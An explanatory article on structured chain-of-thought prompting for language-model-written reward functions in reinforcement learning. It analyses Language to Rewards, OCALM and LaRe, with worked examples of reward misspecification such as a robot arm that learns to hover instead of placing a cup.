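# Structured chain-of-thought prompting for writing reward functions with large language models

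## What a reward function is and what the prompt asks the model to do

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number after each action, and learns to act in ways that bring higher numbers. A reward function computes that number from the state of the environment and the agent's action. Engineers have long written reward functions by hand, and since 2023 researchers have also had large language models write them. They often use structured chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt sets out steps for the model to write down before any code: understand the task, split it into sub-goals (intermediate conditions on the way to completing it), and name measurable quantities. The model then programs the reward. The resulting code tends to look sensible, but that does not establish whether an agent trained on it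 does the task, or how much the prescribed steps contribute to its success.

### A cup and a shelf

For example, suppose a simulated robot arm must put a cup on a shelf. At each time step, the simulator supplies a state s, which gives the positions of the hand, cup and shelf and whether the fingers are holding the cup. The agent chooses an action a, here a set of motor commands. The simulator then computes the next state, and the reward function returns a number for the step. An episode is one attempt at the task, which ends when the cup stands on the shelf with the hand clear of it, or after 200 steps. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, usually a neural network.

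Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come. In the standard notation, as Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, give it, the return from step t is

G<sub>t</sub> = R<sub>t+1</sub> + γR<sub>t+2</sub> + γ²R<sub>t+3</sub> + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives 100 steps later counts about 37% as much.

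The simplest reward for the cup task is 1 when the cup stands free on the shelf and 0 at every other step. A reward like this, which comes only at success or at the end of an episode, is called sparse. It is unambiguous, but a policy learns from it very slowly because an untrained policy moves the arm more or less at random. Suppose the policy grasps the cup in one episode out of a hundred, carries a grasped cup over the shelf one time in a hundred, and then sets it down properly one time in a hundred. Only one episode in a million would earn a reward, and in the rest a near miss would score the same as random movement.

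A dense reward gives the agent something at every step, such as a higher number the closer the cup is to the shelf. Adding intermediate rewards to a sparse one so that the agent learns faster is known as reward shaping. However, the agent learns to collect the intermediate rewards, whatever behaviour they favour. Rewarding closeness to the shelf, for example, also rewards an arm that presses the cup against the shelf's underside. The designer sees this, adds a term for height, trains again, and finds another problem. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) suggests that most reward design proceeds this way. It drew on correspondence about the design process behind eight publications. In all eight cases, the researchers had started with a linear reward function and then changed its weights or terms by trial and error until the learned driving satisfied them.

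Even after this process, a reward fits only the situations its designer had in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Inverse Reward Design* that agents later meet new situations, such as unfamiliar terrain, where maximising the same reward can produce unwanted behaviour. For example, a reward tuned for a robot arm working at an empty shelf would not penalise the arm for knocking glasses onto the floor.

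### Chain-of-thought prompting

The prompting technique was developed for a different kind of problem, answering questions such as arithmetic word problems. In 2022, people usually got a language model to answer a new type of question by putting a few example questions and their answers in the prompt. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added the working between each question and its answer. One test question asked how many apples a cafeteria had left if it started with 23, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more. The model answered 27 when the example in the prompt gave only an answer. With the working added to the same example, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct. The format also suits common-sense questions, such as whether a pear would sink in water. A pear's density is about 0.6 grams per cubic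 centimetre, less than water's, so it would float.

With eight worked examples in the prompt, accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of mathematical word problems, more than doubled for the largest GPT and PaLM models that Wei and colleagues tried. Models well below about 100 billion parameters did not improve; they wrote fluent but illogical working. Wei and colleagues also ran ablations, which remove or alter one part of a method to see what it contributes. Accuracy was about the same as with no working when the model wrote the working after the answer, or wrote a row of dots in place of the working. So the benefit seems to depend on the model writing meaningful steps before it answers.

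Researchers soon found that the worked examples were optional. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) recounts that the instruction "Let's think step by step" is enough to make a model write out its reasoning. Structured chain-of-thought prompting instead specifies the steps or the form they take. Researchers tried this on ordinary programs before they tried it on reward functions.

### The prompt applied to the cup

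Qu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Reward*, print a prompt of this type in full. It requires the model to fill in three fields in order: "Understand" for its reading of the task, "Analyze" for the good and bad behaviours that the available data can reveal, and "Functions" for the code. A version for the cup task, with the sub-goals as a step of their own, could read:

> Task: a robot arm must put the cup on the shelf and let go of it.
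>
> State: hand_pos, cup_pos and shelf_pos, in metres; cup_held and cup_on_shelf, true or false. Action: seven motor commands.
>
> Step 1. Describe the task and the state in your own words.
>
> Step 2. List the sub-goals in order.
>
> Step 3. For each sub-goal, name a quantity that measures progress and that can be computed from the state and action.
>
> Step 4. Write a Python function that returns the reward.

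A plausible reply has four sub-goals: reach the cup, hold it, carry it to the shelf, leave it there. Each gets a reward factor, meaning one quantity, computable from the state and action, that enters the reward. A fifth factor discourages violent movement. The code might then be as follows, where norm is the length of a vector:

```python
def reward(state, action):
    f1 = -norm(state.hand_pos - state.cup_pos)    # reach the cup
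    f2 = float(state.cup_held)                    # hold it
    f3 = -norm(state.cup_pos - state.shelf_pos)   # carry it to the shelf
    f4 = float(state.cup_on_shelf and not state.cup_held)  # leave it there
    f5 = -norm(action) ** 2                       # move gently
    return 1.0*f1 + 1.0*f2 + 2.0*f3 + 50.0*f4 + 0.01*f5
```

This is a weighted sum, with the general form

r(s,a) = w<sub>1</sub>f<sub>1</sub>(s,a) + … + w<sub>k</sub>f<sub>k</sub>(s,a)

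A program can do other things, such as switch factors on and off as the task proceeds, but the weighted sum is most common. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark study from Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, compared six methods, using Claude Opus 5 to write the rewards, and found that most of the reward functions were weighted sums.

The factors f and the weights w are separate choices, and either can be wrong while the other is right. Suppose the arm has brought the cup to just above its place on the shelf with 100 steps left. If it sets the cup down and lets go, the episode ends and f4 contributes 50. If it keeps hold, f2 contributes 1 per step, or 100 in total. (Discounting at 0.99 reduces the 100 to about 63, still more than 50.) The other factors add almost nothing either way, so the arm maximizes its reward by holding the cup above the shelf until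 time runs out. Raising w<sub>4</sub> from 50 to 200 fixes this without changing the factors or the reasoning. None of the prompt's four steps helps the model choose that number, though it is as much a part of the reward specification (the sub-goals, factors, weights and code that together determine the reward) as anything the model reasoned about.

A factor is computable only if every quantity in it exists in the state that the program receives. "Grip the cup gently" is a sensible aim, but the state above contains no finger force. If the model writes `state.grip_force` anyway, the program crashes. If it substitutes a quantity that does exist, the program runs but measures something else, which is worse because there is no error message. Published prompts try to prevent both errors. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes the environment to the model as a set of Python classes,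 so that the available quantities appear under the names the code must use. *MLREF* (2026) prompts the model to take useful variables from the environment as the function's inputs. Qu and colleagues tell the model, "Do not use information you are not given!"

### Why a reward is harder to check than a sum

The apple question has an answer, 9, and anyone can compare the model's reply with it. A reward usually has no such answer until someone has trained a policy on it. The formal statement of the problem, as *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives it, makes the reason visible:

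R* ∈ arg max<sub>R</sub> E[F(A<sub>M</sub>(R))]

Here A<sub>M</sub>(R) is the policy produced by training in environment M on reward R, and F is that policy's score on the real task, for example the share of episodes in which the cup ends up on the shelf. Because F measures the policy rather than R directly, the only way to learn how good a reward is under this definition is to train a policy on it. Training took Xie and colleagues about half an hour per task on one set of simulated manipulation tasks and up to ten hours on another.

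Similarity to an expert's reward for the same task is not a reliable test of a model-written reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* measured how far model-written rewards lay from the ones that ship with the benchmarks, using a distance that is zero when two rewards favour the same policies. This distance had almost no correlation with how well the trained policy did, with rank correlations between closeness and performance of −0.08 on one suite of tasks and +0.08 on another. Comparison with human judgement is a partial substitute. The metric in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) compares the preferences over behaviour that a reward implies with those of a person, though it can mislead if the person's stated preferences are inaccurate.

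We therefore can't assume that a technique proven on word problems also improves reward functions. *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (2025), a case study on digital health, estimated reward functions from samples that language models generated with and without chain-of-thought prompting. Except with the small Llama-3.1-8B, the prompting tended to make the estimates worse for one of the underlying health studies and better for another. The models generated data rather than reward code, so this is only limited, indirect evidence about writing reward functions.

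### Five tests of reliability

A generated reward can be "reliable" in at least five senses, and it can be reliable in some but not in others.

1. The code runs. The invented `grip_force` fails here. This is the cheapest test and the closest to solved: Xie and colleagues execute each program and return any error message to the model, which cut their error rate from 10% to near zero.

2. The code does what the written reasoning says. Qu and colleagues print a sample reply for a simulated humanoid that must stand up. One factor carries the comment that it measures upright orientation. Orientation arrives as four numbers, and the code subtracts the sum of their absolute values from 1. An upright torso, (0, 0, 0, 1), scores 0. A torso turned upside down, (1, 0, 0, 0), also scores 0, while one lying flat scores about −0.41. So the factor rates standing on one's head as highly as standing up. The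 slip need not ruin training in that system, where torso height is a factor in its own right and a network learns how much each factor counts. Checking for such slips requires reasoning to check against, and that is not always there: the *MLREF* prompt lets the model reason internally and forbids it to include the reasoning in its output.

3. The factors track the intended task. Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Reward World Models*, describe a simulated robot hand working a pair of scissors. The language model included a factor for the scissors being open, which sounds right. The agent learned to keep them slightly open and went on collecting reward without ever achieving the goal.

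4. A policy trained on the reward succeeds. In another of Yang and colleagues' tasks, two robot hands must lift a pot, and the model added the pot's momentary lifting speed as a factor. Learning collapsed, which they attribute to the noise in that signal. Success by the benchmark's measure does not settle the previous test, however. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's own reward while at one point pressing on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

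5. Repeated samples agree. The same prompt gives different code each time, and one good reward may be a lucky draw. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows a run in which a model wrote eight rewards for pressing a button. All eight passed the code checks. The best of the resulting policies succeeded 89% of the time and the worst never did. Since each reward trained a single policy, some of that spread may come from chance in the training and not from the rewards themselves.

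## From code generation to the first staged reward prompts

Researchers first tried structured prompts for generating ordinary programs, which are easier to evaluate than reward functions. Unit tests compare a program's output with the correct output on known inputs, so it is simple to measure how much a better prompt helps.

### Plans built like programs

Chain-of-thought prompting at first improved code generation only slightly. *Structured Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Code Generation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested it with ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo-0301) on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. With three example problems and their code in the prompt, 52.47% of the generated programs passed all their tests. Adding reasoning in plain English to the examples raised this only to 53.29%.

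Li and colleagues blame the form of the reasoning. Their paper includes a plain-English plan for a program that finds the largest sum among several lists. The plan is to go through the lists, set a sum to 0, go through the list, add each element to the sum, and update the result if the sum is larger. The plan doesn't show where the inner loop ends, so the update could happen once per list or after every element. The list [5, −3] would count as 2 in the first case and 5 in the second.

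Their remedy was to have the model write the plan out of the parts that programs are made of. There are three: sequences (steps in order), branches (if this, then that) and loops. Any program can be composed from them. The plan also has to begin by naming the program's inputs and outputs. One of the example plans in the prompt, for a function that finds the first repeated character in a string, goes like this, slightly reworded:

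```
Input: text, a string
Output: ch, a character that repeats in text
1: for each character ch in text:
2:     if ch occurs more than once in text:
3:         return ch
4: return None
```

A separate prompt then gives the model its own plan, warns that the plan may contain errors, and asks for the code. The warning is apt even for this example, because the plan and the code that Li and colleagues pair with it compute different functions. On the string "abba", the plan returns a, the first character that occurs twice anywhere, while the code returns b, the first character to recur as it scans the string. Both are defensible readings of "first repeated character". A reward function that departed from its plan in this way would fail the test that the code does what the written reasoning describes, and unit tests on the finished program would not necessarily reveal the mismatch.

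The table below shows ChatGPT's Pass@1 percentages. Pass@1 is the chance that a single generated program passes all its tests, which Li and colleagues estimated from 20 programs per problem. MBPP is another set of Python problems, and MBCPP is a set of C++ problems.

| Prompt | HumanEval | MBPP | MBCPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples without reasoning | 52.47 | 40.00 | 52.58 |
| Plain chain-of-thought | 53.29 | 41.83 | 53.51 |
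| Structured chain-of-thought | 60.64 | 46.98 | 57.06 |
| Structured, without sequences, branches and loops | 55.67 | 43.36 | 54.79 |
| Structured, without stated inputs and outputs | 59.65 | 46.13 | 56.61 |
| Pseudocode as the plan | 55.23 | 43.28 | 54.25 |

Structured plans scored 7.35 points higher than plain reasoning on HumanEval, which Li and colleagues report as a relative gain of 13.79%. With Codex (code-davinci-002), an older OpenAI code-completion model, the gain was about 6 points on HumanEval, from 43.79% to 49.82%, and about 2.6 points on the other two sets.

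Only part of this gain comes from the structure. In the plain chain-of-thought runs, the model wrote its reasoning and code at a temperature of 0.8, which makes the output fairly random. In the structured runs, it wrote the plan at 0.8 but the code at 0, where it always takes the most likely next word. That alone could raise Pass@1. The ablation without sequences, branches and loops is a fairer comparison, because it keeps the separate planning and coding prompts but replaces the structured plan with a plain-English one that states the inputs and outputs. There, the three structures add about 5 points on HumanEval, or two thirds of the full gain, and the proportion is similar on the other two sets. Stating the inputs and outputs adds at most a point.

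More detail in the plan did not help. Pseudocode, which spells out each operation where a structured plan might just say "calculate the sum of the list", scored only slightly above plain reasoning. Li and colleagues think the less detailed plan lets the model choose an approach before working out the implementation. Changing the examples mattered less. With three different sets of example problems, structured prompting scored between 59.36% and 60.64% on HumanEval.

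The advantage also shrinks when the model gets several attempts. ChatGPT solved 77.32% of HumanEval problems at least once in five tries with structured plans, and 75.52% with plain reasoning. So the structure seems mainly to improve a typical attempt, and does less to help the model solve problems it otherwise couldn't. That would still be valuable for rewards, since checking five of them usually means training five policies. However, both models are now several generations old, and a current one may well not gain as much.

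### Structure in the reference material

The structure can also be in the content of the prompt itself. *BODHI* (Chang and Li, 2026), which cites structured chain-of-thought as its inspiration, does this for formal specifications of an operating-system kernel. In each task, the model receives the C code of one system call, a service the kernel provides to programs, and must write a specification in Python. The C code mixes the conditions under which the call is allowed with the changes it makes to the kernel's state, and the specification must separate them. A theorem prover then checks whether the specification gives the right verdicts on correct and faulty versions of the kernel.

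Chang and Li added a 519-line translation guide to the prompt and changed nothing else. In the guide, for example, a C check that returns an error if a process is not running becomes the condition that the process is running. The guide contains no instruction to write intermediate steps. Pass@1 on 245 tasks rose by 11 to 32 percentage points for all nine models they tried. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 74.69% to 96.73%.

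DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model (one trained to reason at length before answering, without being told to), scored lowest both with the guide (40.41%) and without it (26.53%). Chang and Li found that it often wrote reasoning instead of the code block the task required. This failure to follow the format is weak evidence about whether the model understood the kernel.

The gains are probably somewhat inflated, because Chang and Li wrote the guide after studying the correct specifications for the same 49 system calls that the benchmark tests. They argue that the guide contains general rules and no complete answers. But one of its 15 categories covers calls for passing messages between processes, and three of these calls are among those on which Claude Opus 4.6 improved from zero successes in five attempts to five.

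The lesson for reward prompts is that information and prescribed steps can each improve the code, so researchers who change both at once cannot attribute an improvement to the steps alone. This matters for the first system that applied staged prompting to rewards.

### Language to Rewards: describe the motion, then code it

In *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, Yu, Gileadi and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) wanted to let people direct a robot in ordinary English. Language models are trained on little data about motor commands and are poor at producing them. But an instruction like "stand up" describes an outcome, which a reward function can score, so the team had GPT-4 specify the reward and left the movements to an optimiser.

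GPT-4 receives two prompts. The first, the Motion Descriptor, contains a form to fill in. For a four-legged robot, the form covers the height and tilt of the torso, the direction it faces, its speed, and optionally the position and rhythm of each foot. The second, the Reward Coder, lists the functions that the code may call and asks for a program that matches the completed form. In one test, GPT-4 is told that it is late in the afternoon and the robot should head towards the sunset. The form offers four compass directions, so GPT-4 has to choose west before it writes any code. It then only has to express west as an angle, π radians, in the program.

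The functions set the parameters of a reward whose form is fixed:

R(s,a) = −Σ<sub>i</sub> w<sub>i</sub> n<sub>i</sub>(r<sub>i</sub>(s,a,ψ<sub>i</sub>))

Here r<sub>i</sub> is the gap between some quantity and its target ψ<sub>i</sub>, and n<sub>i</sub> turns the gap into a penalty that is zero on target. The formula is the same weighted sum as in the cup example, with each factor f<sub>i</sub> equal to −n<sub>i</sub>(r<sub>i</sub>). For the instruction to stand on two feet like a human, the code on Yu and colleagues' project page sets a target torso height of 0.65 metres and a target pitch of 90 degrees (1.57 radians). The default weights are 1.0 for height and 0.6 for pitch, and each penalty is the square of the gap. A robot on all fours, with its torso level and 0.3 metres up, therefore loses 0.35² ≈ 0.12 for height and 0.6 × 1.57² ≈ 1.48 for pitch.

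In the blog post *Language to rewards for robotic skill synthesis*, two of the researchers, Yu and Xia (2023), explain that language models still found it hard to write a correct reward from scratch, and that users could correct a faulty one only if they understood the code. Engineers therefore wrote all the factors and chose weights that give them roughly equal influence, while GPT-4 picks the targets and decides which factors to switch on. Restricting GPT-4 to these choices rules out most of what went wrong in the cup example, such as a badly chosen weight or a reference to a nonexistent finger force. It also means that the system's success is weak evidence of how well a model can write rewards freely.

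This method does not train a policy either. A planner searches for the sequence of actions with the highest total reward over a limited horizon, the robot carries out the current action, and the planner searches again. This is quick enough for a user to watch the result and correct it, but it does not show whether a reinforcement-learning agent could learn from the same rewards.

Yu and colleagues set 17 tasks in simulation, nine for the four-legged robot and eight for an arm with a five-fingered hand. For each task, GPT-4 produced ten rewards, and the planner ran 50 times on each. The repeated runs help separate bad rewards from bad luck in execution. When the reward was right, the planner succeeded almost every time on most tasks, although results varied more for standing on two feet and setting a banana upright.

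The best-known result is that the system handled 90% of the tasks, while Code-as-Policies handled only 50%. In Code-as-Policies, the model calls ready-made skills such as walking or closing the hand instead of writing a reward. The right comparison for judging the staged prompt is between the full system and the Reward Coder alone, both using GPT-4 on the same tasks. Yu and colleagues present this comparison in charts and call the motion description a significant improvement. They also say that the full system had a clearly higher success rate on 11 of the 17 tasks and a comparable one on the other six, but they don't give separate counts for Code-as-Policies and the Reward Coder alone.

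The printed samples show what the description contributed. Asked to turn on a tap, GPT-4 with the Reward Coder alone produced one reward factor:

```python
set_joint_fraction_reward("faucet", 1)
```

With the motion description it produced two:

```python
set_l2_distance_reward("palm", "faucet_handle")
set_joint_fraction_reward("faucet", 1)
```

The added line rewards the hand for getting close to the handle. Without it, the planner gets no useful feedback until the hand happens to move the tap, which is the problem of sparse rewards again. Yu and colleagues often saw the same omission when the Reward Coder alone wrote a reward for opening a drawer.

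But GPT-4 did not have to discover that sub-goal. The form for the arm begins with a compulsory line stating which object the palm should move close to. An engineer had already decided that every task starts with reaching for something, and the model only had to name the object. The idea was not entirely absent from the direct version, since the Reward Coder prompt includes an example in which the palm approaches an apple. Similarly, for the four-legged robot, the Motion Descriptor gives the height of the torso when the robot stands on two feet, 0.65 metres, while the Reward Coder prompt gives only its height on four. Removing the description therefore removes a fact that the standing task needs, along with a step of reasoning. The experiment shows that the form helps, but not how much of the help comes from writing the description and how much from what the engineers put into the form.

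People did part of the decomposition as well. The reward cannot change over time, so a user who wanted an apple put away in a drawer gave four instructions in turn: open the drawer, put the apple inside, let go and move the hand away, and close the drawer. GPT-4 wrote a new reward for each. In another demonstration, the user had to explain that a moonwalk means moving backwards while the feet appear to step forwards. When the team moved the system to a real arm, the planner had found manoeuvres that the hardware could not perform, so they had to write an extra penalty by hand to keep the movements steady. With this penalty, the arm could push and grasp objects.

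### OCALM: helper functions first

*OCALM* (Kaufmann, Blüml et al., 2024) gave the model more freedom. It used gpt-4-turbo to write complete reward functions for four Atari games, then trained policies on them. The model received a short description of each game and the Python classes for its objects, such as a ball or a car, with their positions and sizes. It did not have access to the game's score.

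The prompting has three stages. The model first writes helper functions that detect relevant events and relations, such as two objects colliding. It then writes a reward function, which may use those helpers. Finally it adjusts the reward to lie between −1 and 1. For Freeway, in which a chicken must cross ten lanes of traffic, the model wrote helpers that detect a collision, check whether the chicken has reached the top, and measure its progress. The reward that uses them is

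r = 0.1 × (160 − y)/160 + 1 (if at the top) − 1 (if hit by a car)

where y is the chicken's distance from the top of a screen 160 pixels high. A chicken halfway up earns 0.05 per step.

The direct version uses a single prompt to generate the reward function, with the same model, game descriptions and object classes. Kaufmann and colleagues trained three policies on each reward for 10 million frames and measured them by the real game score. The table gives the mean scores and standard deviations. The scores for random play come from an earlier study that used an older version of the games.

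| Game | Trained on the real score | Staged prompt | Direct prompt | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.8 ± 0.2 | 32.4 ± 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | 17.5 ± 0.5 | 16.4 ± 1.4 | −15.8 ± 3.5 | −20.7 |
| Seaquest | 1,132 ± 271 | 672 ± 28 | 243 ± 86 | 68 |
| Skiing | −23,921 ± 10,529 | −28,578 ± 2,842 | −30,000 | −17,098 |

Freeway shows the largest difference, which is due to faulty code in the direct reward. Kaufmann and colleagues report that this code fails to identify the player's chicken. The printed program seems to have another fault. It adds the chicken's vertical movement to the reward, under a comment about rewarding upward moves, but y falls as the chicken climbs. If movement means the change in y, as it does elsewhere in the generated code, climbing 8 pixels gives a reward of −0.15 and dropping back 8 pixels gives 0.05. This would discourage an agent from crossing the road.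 The staged version avoided the mistake by measuring position instead of movement, though its prompts did not specify this.

In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, rescues divers and shoots at sharks and enemy submarines. The staged reward function credits hits on both sharks and submarines, but the direct one credits only hits on submarines, even though the description mentions both. That omission may explain part of the gap in scores, but the two programs also differ in other ways, including how they detect collisions. Both scores are very small compared with the 20,182 that Kaufmann and colleagues cite for a human player.

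The Pong result is unclear because the paper's table and text conflict. In the table, the staged prompt is more than 30 points ahead, but Kaufmann and colleagues write that the two versions performed equivalently. The staged reward is also a little odd because it gives 0.1 when the ball touches either paddle, including the opponent's, so ten touches in a rally earn the same reward as winning a point.

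Neither prompt produced a useful reward for Skiing. Both scores are worse than random play, but so is the average for policies trained on the real score, so we can't learn much about the prompts from this game.

Of the separate stages, writing helper functions probably contributed most, though the final rewards use only ten of the 18 helpers that the model wrote across the four games. In Seaquest they use one of five, and the unused ones include a function that fires a torpedo, which is part of playing the game rather than scoring it. Kaufmann and colleagues did not test the rescaling separately. They suggest that its absence may have hurt the direct version, yet three of the four direct rewards already stay within −1 and 1 or include comments that they should. Even with rescaling, the model has to estimate the ratios between the weights. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that a model writing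 a reward in one attempt may lack information about how often each event occurs, which it would need to balance them. Eureka, a 2023 system, instead revises its rewards after training.

OCALM compares prompts using the same model and games, but it tests only one reward per prompt for each game. Training three policies on a reward shows how much the training varies, but not whether the model would write the same bug again. Yu and colleagues' ten rewards per task are better evidence on that point. OCALM's direct prompt also tells the model to give no explanation except in code comments, an instruction missing from the staged prompts. Some of the staged version's advantage might therefore disappear if the direct version could reason before writing the code. Li and colleagues included a baseline with such free-form reasoning for ordinary programs. Neither Yu and colleagues nor Kaufmann and colleagues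 did so for rewards, so their results support staged prompting over no written reasoning, but don't show whether the prescribed stages work better than reasoning the model organises itself.

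## LaRe: the model names the factors and a network learns their weights

OCALM's language model had to set how much each event counted before any agent had played the game. In LaRe, which Qu and colleagues built with GPT-4o, the language model writes code that computes the reward factors, and a neural network then learns from the agent's own episodes how to combine them. The name is short for "latent reward", their term for the list of factor values at each step.

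LaRe is meant for tasks in which the agent receives a single reward at the end of an episode. The difficulty is credit assignment, or working out how much each of perhaps a thousand steps contributed to that reward.

### The prompt and the merged answer

The prompt starts with instructions that are the same for every task, then describes the task and lists what each number in the state means. GPT-4o then fills in the "Understand", "Analyze" and "Functions" fields, and the code in "Functions" returns a list of factors. For the cup task, the code could compute the same f1 to f5 as before, but its last line would be `return [f1, f2, f3, f4, f5]`, without weighting or summing them.

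None of the fields is for sub-goals, so LaRe applies the same function at every step of an episode. *Skill-Latent Rewards* (2026), which uses LaRe as a baseline, instead has a vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text) predict which sub-goal is active, then scores each step against that sub-goal.

For the humanoid that must stand up, GPT-4o's analysis covers the height of the torso, the angles and speeds of the body, and the torques at the joints. Its code turns these into six factors:

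- f1: the height of the torso
- f2: how upright the torso is
- f3: how slowly the torso moves
- f4: how close the joint angles are to zero
- f5: how slowly the joints turn
- f6: how little torque the motors apply

The last four all have the form 1/(1 + x), which is 1 when x is 0 and falls towards 0 as x grows.

Qu and colleagues point out that height and safe control also appear in the benchmark's own reward, and take this as a sign that GPT-4o understood the task. But their task description includes the instruction to "maintain safe control and prevent excessive torque norm". That instruction is missing from the otherwise nearly identical description on Farama Foundation's *Humanoid Standup*, the documentation page for the task. So the prompt already contained the torque factor. As with the translation guide in BODHI, some of what looks like good reasoning may come from information the model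 was given.

GPT-4o answers the prompt five times. A further prompt then shows it all five functions and asks for a new one that includes every factor in them, plus any important ones they missed. Taking the union of the answers instead of a vote protects against omissions but not against misleading factors. If each answer independently has a 50% chance of including a particular useful factor, all five will miss it only about 3% of the time. But if each has a 20% chance of including a particular misleading factor, at least one will include it 67% of the time. The method therefore depends on a later stage that can discount poor factors.

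### Running the code on random states

Before training, Qu and colleagues run the merged function on states and actions collected at random. If it crashes, GPT-4o receives the error message and rewrites the function, repeating until it runs. The table below shows how often the functions ran with and without this check. It also shows how closely the factors and the raw numbers in the state each correlate with the benchmark's true per-step reward.

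| Task | Ran without the check | Ran with the check | Average correlation, factors | Average correlation, raw state | Factors (average) | Numbers in the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation, 6 agents | 0% | 100% | 0.50 | 0.02 | 5.6 | 26 |
| Predator and prey, 6 agents | 20% | 100% | 0.12 | 0.01 | 5.4 | 28 |
| HalfCheetah | 40% | 100% | 0.53 | 0.22 | 4.8 | 17 |
| HumanoidStandup | 40% | 100% | 0.49 | 0.20 | 5.6 | 376 |

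In cooperative navigation, the agents must cover a set of landmarks without colliding. In the predator task, they chase faster prey. HalfCheetah is a two-dimensional robot that must run as fast as possible.

The percentages are all multiples of 20 and the factor counts are multiples of 0.2, which suggests five functions per task. That is too few to estimate the rates precisely. With a true success rate of 45%, all five functions would still fail about one time in twenty. The 100% column follows from the procedure, which doesn't stop until the code works. It shows that GPT-4o could repair its errors, though the paper doesn't report how many attempts this took.

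Even so, most of the functions crashed at first, compared with about 10% in Xie and colleagues' Text2Reward. One possible reason is that Text2Reward describes the environment as Python classes, while LaRe uses a numbered list and requires every factor to be an array of a particular shape. A current model would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

Judged by their average correlation with the reward, the factors track the task much better than the raw state does, but the average exaggerates the difference. The humanoid's reward depends almost entirely on the height of its torso, which is one of the 376 raw numbers as well as one of the six factors. Averaging its correlation with those of the other 375 raw numbers hides this. The comparison shows that GPT-4o usefully discarded many irrelevant numbers, but not that its factors contain more information. In the predator task, even the factors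 correlate only weakly with the reward.

### A factor that favours lying down

The humanoid's second factor passed the check, but it doesn't measure upright orientation as its comment claims. It takes the torso's orientation as a unit quaternion, four numbers (w, x, y, z) whose squares add up to 1, and computes

f<sub>2</sub> = 1 − (|w| + |x| + |y| + |z|)

A quaternion describes a rotation away from some reference pose. For a rotation by an angle θ, w is cos(θ/2), and the other three numbers give the axis of the rotation multiplied by sin(θ/2). With no rotation, the quaternion is (1, 0, 0, 0), which GPT-4o's comment gives as the ideal. That choice would make sense if the reference pose were standing.

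For this robot, the reference pose is lying down. According to Farama Foundation, the episode starts with the humanoid on the ground, its torso 0.105 metres up and its orientation at (1, 0, 0, 0), apart from slight random noise. *Mujoco* (2020), a blog post that reprints the robot's model file, confirms that the unrotated model is lying down, with its head 0.15 metres to one side of the torso's centre and its legs stretched out horizontally on the other. The description of this factor under the five tests of reliability was based on the code's comment alone, so it reversed the scores for standing and lying.

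The scores below are a calculation from the formula and the model file, and do not come from the LaRe paper.

| Pose | (w, x, y, z) | f<sub>2</sub> |
|---|---|---|
| Lying flat, as at the start | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Lying flat, rolled over | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Standing | (0.71, 0, 0.71, 0) | −0.41 |
| Upside down | (0.71, 0, −0.71, 0) | −0.41 |
| Standing, after a quarter turn on the spot | (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | −1 |

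The robot starts with a score of zero, the highest possible. Standing always scores lower, and the factor can't distinguish standing from being upside down because taking absolute values removes the sign that separates them. The score also depends on which way the robot faces, and a quarter turn on the spot lowers a standing robot's score to −1, the lowest possible. LaRe's prompt lists w last, as did the documentation for the version of the task that it used, while Farama Foundation's current page lists w first, but the order of the four numbers doesn't change the sum.

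More reasoning would probably not have prevented this. The printed prompt labels the numbers as the x-, y-, z- and w-orientation of the torso but does not give their values at the start of an episode, which GPT-4o needed to determine which pose the numbers describe. A check on the starting state could also have caught the mistake, because an "upright" factor that reaches its maximum while the robot lies on the floor is suspicious. Running the function on random states only shows whether the code crashes.

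The mistake would matter a good deal if someone simply added up the factors. When the robot lies still with its joints straight and its motors off, f2 to f6 are all at or near their maximum, so only f1, the height, rewards getting up. By the dimensions in the model file, the torso is about 1.2 metres up when the robot stands straight, so standing raises f1 by about 1.1. With equal weights, f2 would cancel about 40% to 90% of that gain, depending on which way the robot faced.

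### Fitting the weights to the episode's return

LaRe avoids this problem by learning how to combine the factors. The network, which Qu and colleagues call the decoder, takes the factor values at one step and outputs a reward for that step. Training adjusts its parameters ψ to minimise

L(ψ) = E<sub>τ</sub>[(R(τ) − Σ<sub>t</sub> f<sub>ψ</sub>(φ(s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>)))²]

Here τ is an episode, R(τ) is the return the agent received at the end of it, φ is GPT-4o's function and f<sub>ψ</sub> is the decoder. The loss for each episode is the squared difference between the return and the sum of the decoder's rewards over all the steps. The loss does not include a correct reward for any individual step, but the same decoder scores every step in every episode, so it has to learn a rule whose totals match the returns across many episodes. The agent trains on the per-step rewards, its new episodes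 go into the data, and the decoder updates again.

For example, suppose the cup task gives 1 for an episode in which the cup ends up free on the shelf and 0 for any other. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the decoder be a weighted sum of two factors, f2 for holding the cup and f4 for leaving it on the shelf. In one episode, the arm holds the cup for 40 steps and then sets it down. In another, it holds the cup for all 200 steps. The totals match if

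40w<sub>2</sub> + w<sub>4</sub> = 1 and 200w<sub>2</sub> = 0

so w<sub>2</sub> = 0 and w<sub>4</sub> = 1. The decoder has learned that holding the cup is worth nothing in itself. That removes the incentive to hover above the shelf, which the hand-picked weights had created.

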